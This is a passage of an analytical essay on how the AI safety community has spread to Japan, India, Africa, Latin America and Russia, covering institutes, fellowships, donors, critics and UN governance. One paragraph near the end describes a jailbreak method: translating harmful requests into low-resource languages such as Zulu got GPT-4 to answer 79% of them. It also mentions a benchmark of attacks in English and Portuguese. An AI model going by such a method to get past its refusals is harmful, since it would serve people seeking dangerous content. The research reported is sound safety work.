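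In some ways Naver now takes safety more seriously as an organisation. It set up an AI Safety Center in March 2026, and its board has the final say on major safety decisions. Naver could argue that tests for catastrophic capabilities make little sense for a company whose models are well behind the frontier, but METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a template for such companies. It has a developer begin with preliminary tests that need few resources and add stronger measures as its models improve. Naver could have kept a short policy like this alongside its new rules for services.

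### Japan's two routes

Japan's government created an AI safety institute in February 2024, three months after the Bletchley summit. In its guidance on evaluating AI, the institute cites Britain's Inspect program and the interim version of Bengio's international report, along with an American government framework, a Singaporean testing tool and several commercial products. The institute's director, Akiko Murakami, took part in the first Singapore meeting, and a colleague contributed to the second. The community's ideas have reached the institute mainly through other governments and mainstream scientists. Japan would probably have created an institute anyway to keep pace with Britain and the United States, its closest partners on AI.

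The community has a more direct counterpart in the AI Alignment Network, a non-profit that Japanese researchers founded in 2023 to encourage alignment work in Japan. One of its directors, Hiroshi Yamakawa, had already spent years promoting research on general AI modelled on the human brain. He also considered how such machines could coexist in harmony with people before alignment became a popular subject, so Western writers did not have to persuade him to take general AI seriously.

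Noeon Research, a local AI company, was the main organiser of conferences on technical AI safety in Tokyo in April 2024 and April 2025. They gave Japanese researchers a chance to meet foreign alignment specialists, which matters because the field is small and much technical discussion in Japan takes place in Japanese, but a conference lasts only a day or two. The national institute's best-documented contact with the community was in Singapore, where Murakami was named on the same document as researchers from METR and Redwood.

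Japan has reached the third level, lasting institutions. No Japanese developer was among the 12 companies with frameworks that METR found in December 2025.

### India's case for access

India announced its safety institute in January 2025 as part of a government programme that also subsidises computing power for Indian companies and researchers. The institute is a network of universities and other partners. The government's safety programme has funded work on bias, privacy, deepfakes and ways to make a model forget data. The government did not mention loss of control over AI when it announced the institute.

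The Indian government's priorities were even clearer at the AI Impact Summit, which it held in New Delhi in February 2026. The series had begun at Bletchley as a summit on AI safety, but in New Delhi safe and trusted AI was one of seven themes, alongside others such as jobs, science and wider access to computing power.

The Indian argument for this order of priorities starts from what people lose without a technology. An AI system that works in Marathi or Tamil could advise a farmer about a crop disease or help a nurse in a village without a doctor. Each year of delay harms people, mostly in poor countries. By contrast, nobody has yet shown that AI will escape human control. At the Paris summit in February 2025, which India co-chaired, Prime Minister Narendra Modi said that governing AI also meant ensuring access for everyone, especially in poorer countries, where computing power, skills,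 data and money were scarcest.

The argument is also about power, because American and Chinese companies control most of the leading models and American companies design the best chips. If rich countries restrict the technology after their own companies have built it, they may keep their lead, whatever their motives. India has faced similar restrictions before. Other countries limited exports of nuclear technology to it for decades after its first nuclear test in 1974.

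People in the community usually reply that a catastrophe would not spare countries that had no part in causing it. An engineered virus would spread to India wherever it began, and poorer states would have fewer hospital beds and less money to respond with. They also deny that safety and access have to compete. Bengio and colleagues say that worries about reliability and security are among the main obstacles to adopting AI agents, so safety research could help people use them sooner. Their 2026 priorities include child sexual abuse material, manipulated images and harm to vulnerable users, which are already problems in India. An official from India's IT ministry and Urvashi Aneja of Digital Futures Lab, an Indian research group, contributed to the document.

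The first half of this reply is strong, because India's interest in preventing a pandemic doesn't depend on who builds the most capable models. The second half is convincing for safety research but less so for restrictions. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have limited exports of advanced AI chips to most of the world, including India. Anthropic supported the rule with some changes. The Trump administration dropped it in May, before companies had to comply. An Indian official who remembers the rule has good reason to ask what India would lose under an AI safety proposal.

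Some of the community's fellowships are open to Indian researchers. Impact Academy's Global AI Safety Fellowship, for example, offered placements with partners including FAR.AI and Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley. Fellows can learn a great deal there, but the most obvious jobs afterwards are in Berkeley or London. India needs people who know the technical arguments and can also judge them against the country's own needs. A placement abroad teaches only the arguments, so the community's field-building has done little to produce such people.

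India signed the 2023 Bletchley declaration, which warned of catastrophic harm from the most capable models, so it has reached the second level, public agreement. Its safety institute does not clearly raise it to the third, because although the institute may last, the community's ideas had little influence on it and it works mostly on other problems.

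## How far does it reach in Africa, Latin America and Russia?

Africa and Latin America have no frontier AI companies, and Russia's main developers, Yandex and Sberbank, are well behind the American and Chinese leaders. A safety framework like G42's would therefore have little to govern in most of these countries. The safety community has mostly funded courses, camps and fellowships there. Its best-known work in Russia is Eliezer Yudkowsky's fan fiction, "Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality".

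### From a course to a job

A newcomer often starts with a course from BlueDot Impact, a London non-profit whose students discuss set readings online in small groups. Local organisers may run the same course in person. The next step is a short research programme with a mentor and perhaps a stipend, followed by an application to an organisation abroad.

Much of this depends on one or two people who keep in touch with everybody else. *Running the Bogota hub of Apart's Global South AI Safety* describes how an organiser in Colombia followed up a weekend hackathon with a picnic, one-to-one conversations and daily WhatsApp posts of entry-level openings. The organiser also steered participants towards BlueDot courses and an effective altruism conference in New York.

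The organiser wanted to copy the Buenos Aires AI Safety Hub (BAISH), which was founded in 2024 and has more than 250 people in its WhatsApp group. According to its appeal for donations on Manifund, *Help the Argentinian AI Safety Community Grow*, BAISH has taught more than 80 people, many of them in eight BlueDot groups. It also started a technical research fellowship, which took six scholars in late 2025 and planned to take 15 in its second round.

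### Small budgets and short lives

The ILINA Program in Kenya began its seminar and fellowship around 2022. Its coordinator, Cecil Abungu, is a lecturer at Strathmore Law School in Nairobi and an affiliate of the Cambridge existential risk centre (CSER) that Jaan Tallinn co-founded, according to CSER's *Cecil Abungu*. Open Philanthropy gave him $294,000 for a fellowship on effective altruism and longtermism for students from English-speaking Africa.

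ILINA's 2024 call for applications offered undergraduates a 12-week seminar, in Nairobi or online, and offered recent graduates $3,500 to attend the seminar and then spend about three months on a research project. ILINA later sought money on Manifund for $12,000 stipends, closer to what similar fellowships elsewhere pay (*ILINA Junior Research Fellowship*).

South Africa has the best-paid programme. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close* reports that AI Safety South Africa brought ten fellows to Cape Town for three months in early 2026, with mentors from Google DeepMind, MIT and elsewhere. The foundation supported the fellowship, which offered $3,000 a month plus housing. More than 1,000 people applied, but this is a poor measure of African interest because the applicants included candidates from Oxford and Stanford as well as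 Africans, according to Manifund's *Fund a Fellow for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship*.

Groups without a foreign backer operate with much less money. In *AI Safety East Africa (AISEA)*, Mercy Kyalo describes a volunteer course that enrolled 40 people from six countries in 2025, of whom 22 finished. Her appeal for $5,000 had raised nothing with a month left.

A large grant does not guarantee that a programme will last. Open Philanthropy gave Condor Camp, a residential programme where Brazilian students discussed existential risk, $301,197 and then a further $652,465, recorded in *Condor Camp Summer Program for Brazilian Students 2024*. The camp helped students in Rio de Janeiro start their own AI safety group in July 2023. But *Latin America in search of its stake in AI safety*, an overview by a Brazilian researcher, reports that Condor Camp has since wound down, and so has a similar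 fellowship in Mexico City.

BAISH lists four grants worth $60,500, about a sixteenth of what Condor received from its two, although Coefficient Giving also supported BAISH's research fellowship. Sixteen volunteers run the hub, and they wanted $27,000 to employ one full-time and one part-time organiser for six months because their earlier grants could not be used for salaries. BAISH has outlasted Condor, but it is only about two years old.

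The Brazilian overview puts Open Philanthropy's spending on AI safety groups in Latin America at roughly $800,000. That figure must be too low, since Condor's two grants alone come to more than $950,000. But the overview is right that the field depends on very few donors, nearly all foreign and linked to effective altruism. The collapse of Sam Bankman-Fried's company FTX forced groups across the region to cancel outreach. Local universities also have reason to hesitate before joining programmes that an American movement funds.

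### Do the best people leave?

The available figures suggest that this system relocates very few people, although critics say it finds talented people in poorer countries and sends them to London or Berkeley.

| Programme | People involved | What they did next |
|---|---|---|
| BAISH, since 2024 | More than 250 in its WhatsApp group | At least 5 took full-time AI safety jobs; 20 joined outside fellowships or training |
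| Condor's South African camp, November 2024 | 24 | About 8 applied for entry-level programmes and 2 reached the later stages; 6 worked on new university groups |

The groups supplied these figures while asking for money, so they had an incentive to count generously. It is also unclear from the employers' names how many people emigrated. BAISH members went to 80,000 Hours in London, but also to organisations such as Apart Research, where staff can work remotely. Many of the 20 outside placements were in short or part-time programmes, and some people attended more than one.

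Losing five engineers will hardly affect Argentina, but it might hurt the country's AI safety field. The Brazilian overview found no university laboratory in Latin America devoted to technical alignment, and few senior people who could start one. Someone who wants to do this work full-time therefore has almost no local job to give up by leaving, but each capable person who leaves makes such jobs harder to create. A commenter who advises people in Chile thought these departures were unfortunate but unavoidable, because most of the strongest opportunities are in the United States, China, Britain or the European Union.

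Researchers who move abroad can still help groups in their home region. Clarissa Rios Rojas, a Peruvian researcher at the Cambridge centre, has advised a Spanish-language group that works on Latin American disaster planning. Others find posts within their own region. One of ILINA's junior scholars is also a research assistant at the University of Cape Town, according to Tech Policy Press' *Gathoni Ireri*.

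A better test of talent drain would follow the participants for five years and compare them with applicants who narrowly missed a place. Many Argentine programmers already work for foreign companies, so some of BAISH's members would probably have done so anyway.

### The Harry Potter campaign in Russia

The community reached far more people in Russia with fiction. In *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, which Eliezer Yudkowsky published online between 2010 and 2015, Harry has a scientist for an adoptive father and tests magic by experiment. The story is mainly about clear thinking, but it led many readers to LessWrong and from there to Yudkowsky's writing on AI.

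In 2018 Mikhail Samin organised a crowdfunding campaign to print the Russian translation, which volunteers had already put online. The campaign raised more than 11 million roubles, roughly $170,000 at the time, and paid for 21,000 three-volume copies. Many went to backers, and the organisers gave others to libraries and to winners of school olympiads, the competitions through which Russia identifies many of its best young mathematicians and programmers.

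The campaign chose its audience well, since a teenager who won one of these books could easily be working at Yandex by now. But there is no public evidence that the campaign changed how any Russian company develops AI. No Russian company signed the Seoul commitments, and none was among the 12 developers with safety frameworks that METR counted in December 2025. LessWrong's 2024 census had only seven respondents in Russia, very few compared with the 21,000 copies, though the census was in English.

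The Russian document that most suggests influence from the AI safety community is the AI ethics code that Sberbank, Yandex and other organisations signed in October 2021. Its clause on controlling recursive self-improvement recommends that developers cooperate to prevent threats from "strong" AI, and says the state should control such systems. Yudkowsky had been writing about self-improving machines for two decades, but so had many science-fiction authors and computer scientists, and there is no known contact linking the community to the code. The code is voluntary and includes no test of whether a company complies.

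Anyone the community influenced in Russia may since have left. The Russian government estimated that about 100,000 IT specialists moved abroad in 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine. Samin now works on AI risk in the West.

### Whose risks come first?

*The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), by Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, made the broadest attack on the community's priorities. Gebru is an Ethiopian-born computer scientist whom Google forced out in 2020, and Torres is an American philosopher who was once a longtermist. TESCREAL is their acronym for seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The paper traces these movements to twentieth-century eugenics through a shared ambition to improve the human species.

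In their view, the same beliefs and donors support both the companies racing to build artificial general intelligence and the people warning about it. They argue that nobody can properly test a system that is supposed to do everything, so developers should build tools for defined tasks instead. They also think talk of a future catastrophe draws attention and money away from people AI already harms.

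The point about donors is sound, since Dustin Moskovitz and Tallinn both paid for safety research and invested in Anthropic. The argument from eugenics is weaker, because who first made a prediction about how machines will behave doesn't affect whether it is true. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the claim about attention in experiments, published in 2025, with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. People who read about catastrophic risks worried more about them, but no less about present harms. This is little evidence about funding, because money a donor spends on one cause can't also be spent on another.

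The Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales (ORCG), which Rios Rojas advised, shows how donors' priorities can prevail. Its board was led by Jaime Sevilla, who directs the AI research group Epoch, and Juan García, who studies how to feed people after a global disaster. *Introducing the new Riesgos Catastróficos Globales team* (Sevilla, García and colleagues, 2023) announced that the team had three months' funding and would begin with food. Within a year the observatory had contributed material on extreme food shortages to the work on Argentina's national disaster plan, according to *Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales (ORCG) Recap 2023* (Torres Celis, Ulloa and colleagues, 2023).

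Open Philanthropy then made ORCG two grants for AI work. *Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales AI Policy Work* records $110,000 for work in the European Union and Latin America, and *Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales AI Risk Explorer* records $212,510 for a website about AI risks. Much of the AI work in 2024 concerned European law. ORCG later made an emergency appeal for at least $55,000 because everything except its AI work was at risk of closing, including plans for food shortages in Brazil and a biosecurity workshop in Mexico. The case shows that foreign donors paid for AI work while the group's plans for its own region ran short of money. It does not show that AI risk took money from work on discrimination or labour, because the projects at risk also dealt with catastrophes.

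African and Latin American critics often start from harms they can already see, such as the treatment of workers. In January 2023, *Time* reported that a contractor for OpenAI had paid Kenyan workers less than $2 an hour to label descriptions of violence and sexual abuse, so that ChatGPT could learn to avoid such material. This work to make the chatbot safer for its users harmed some of the people who did it. The Ethiopian cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane has compared foreign technology companies' collection of data in Africa to colonial extraction.

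At the launch of an AI safety hub at the University of Cape Town, Chinasa Okolo, who founded the research organisation Technecultura, said that mainstream AI safety often leaves out "the lived realities of the Global South" (TechAfrica News, 2025). She called for tests in more languages, investment in regional infrastructure and public participation in governing AI. The British and Canadian governments support the hub through a development programme (Creamer Media, *UK backs new AI initiatives in Africa to promote safe, inclusive innovation*, 2025), so it can pursue that agenda without money from effective altruists.

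Her point about language also matters to anyone worried about catastrophe. In 2023 researchers at Brown University translated harmful English requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu. By trying several of these languages, they got GPT-4 to answer 79% of the requests. Someone in Berlin could exploit the same weakness with a translation program. Researchers at the Federal University of Goiás in Brazil have since built MiJaBench, a benchmark of English and Portuguese attacks on models. They found that how often a model refuses harmful requests can change sharply depending on which minority group the requests target.

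Safety researchers from these regions reply that their countries would suffer in a catastrophe without having a say in the decisions that caused it. *Latin America in search of its stake in AI safety* describes the region's countries as consumers with little influence over how companies build and release models. It also warns that poorly protected health and biological databases could give attackers material for a biological weapon. Abungu has published on both discrimination by algorithms and poorer countries' role in governing catastrophic risk.

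The Brazilian author finds the two sets of concerns closest in "gradual disempowerment", the idea that people could gradually lose control of the economy, culture and the state as AI makes their participation unnecessary. Latin American scholars have long written in similar terms about dependence on foreign technology. The comparison is helpful but incomplete, because a country could escape dependence on American companies by building its own AI, and its citizens might still lose control to that AI.

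### A vote at the United Nations

Latin American governments have taken their AI rules mostly from the European Union. Their laws and bills cover prohibited uses, transparency and fundamental rights, but none includes a provision on loss of control, according to the Brazilian overview. Brazil's main bill goes furthest, with language on systemic risk and a ban on autonomous weapons.

ACTS's *UK-Kenya AI Challenge Fund* reports that Kenyan policymakers visited Britain in June 2024, and that the exchange led to a recommendation for a national AI safety institute modelled on Britain's. Kenya joined the international network of safety institutes that November, represented by its technology envoy, Philip Thigo.

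These governments have more weight at the UN, where African, Latin American and Caribbean states have 87 of the General Assembly's 193 votes. In August 2025, after negotiations led by Costa Rica and Spain, the Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Both ideas came from an earlier UN advisory body. Its 39 members included Thigo and the Russian scholar Anna Abramova, as well as Tallinn, who is part of the AI safety community, and Birhane, one of the community's best-known critics.

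African organisations have used the UN's Global Dialogue to press their own priorities. The African Observatory on Responsible AI's *Submission to the UN call for written input for the Global Dialogue* argues that AI brings Africans different opportunities and challenges from those elsewhere. Okolo has also worked on AI policy in the UN's digital technology office.

The panel may assess evidence but cannot tell governments what to do, and its mandate excludes military AI. The Trump administration has rejected any attempt by international bodies to govern AI centrally. Unlike the African and Latin American states, Russia can veto binding resolutions in the Security Council. It could use that veto to block a treaty's enforcement, but not to make an American or Chinese company test a model.
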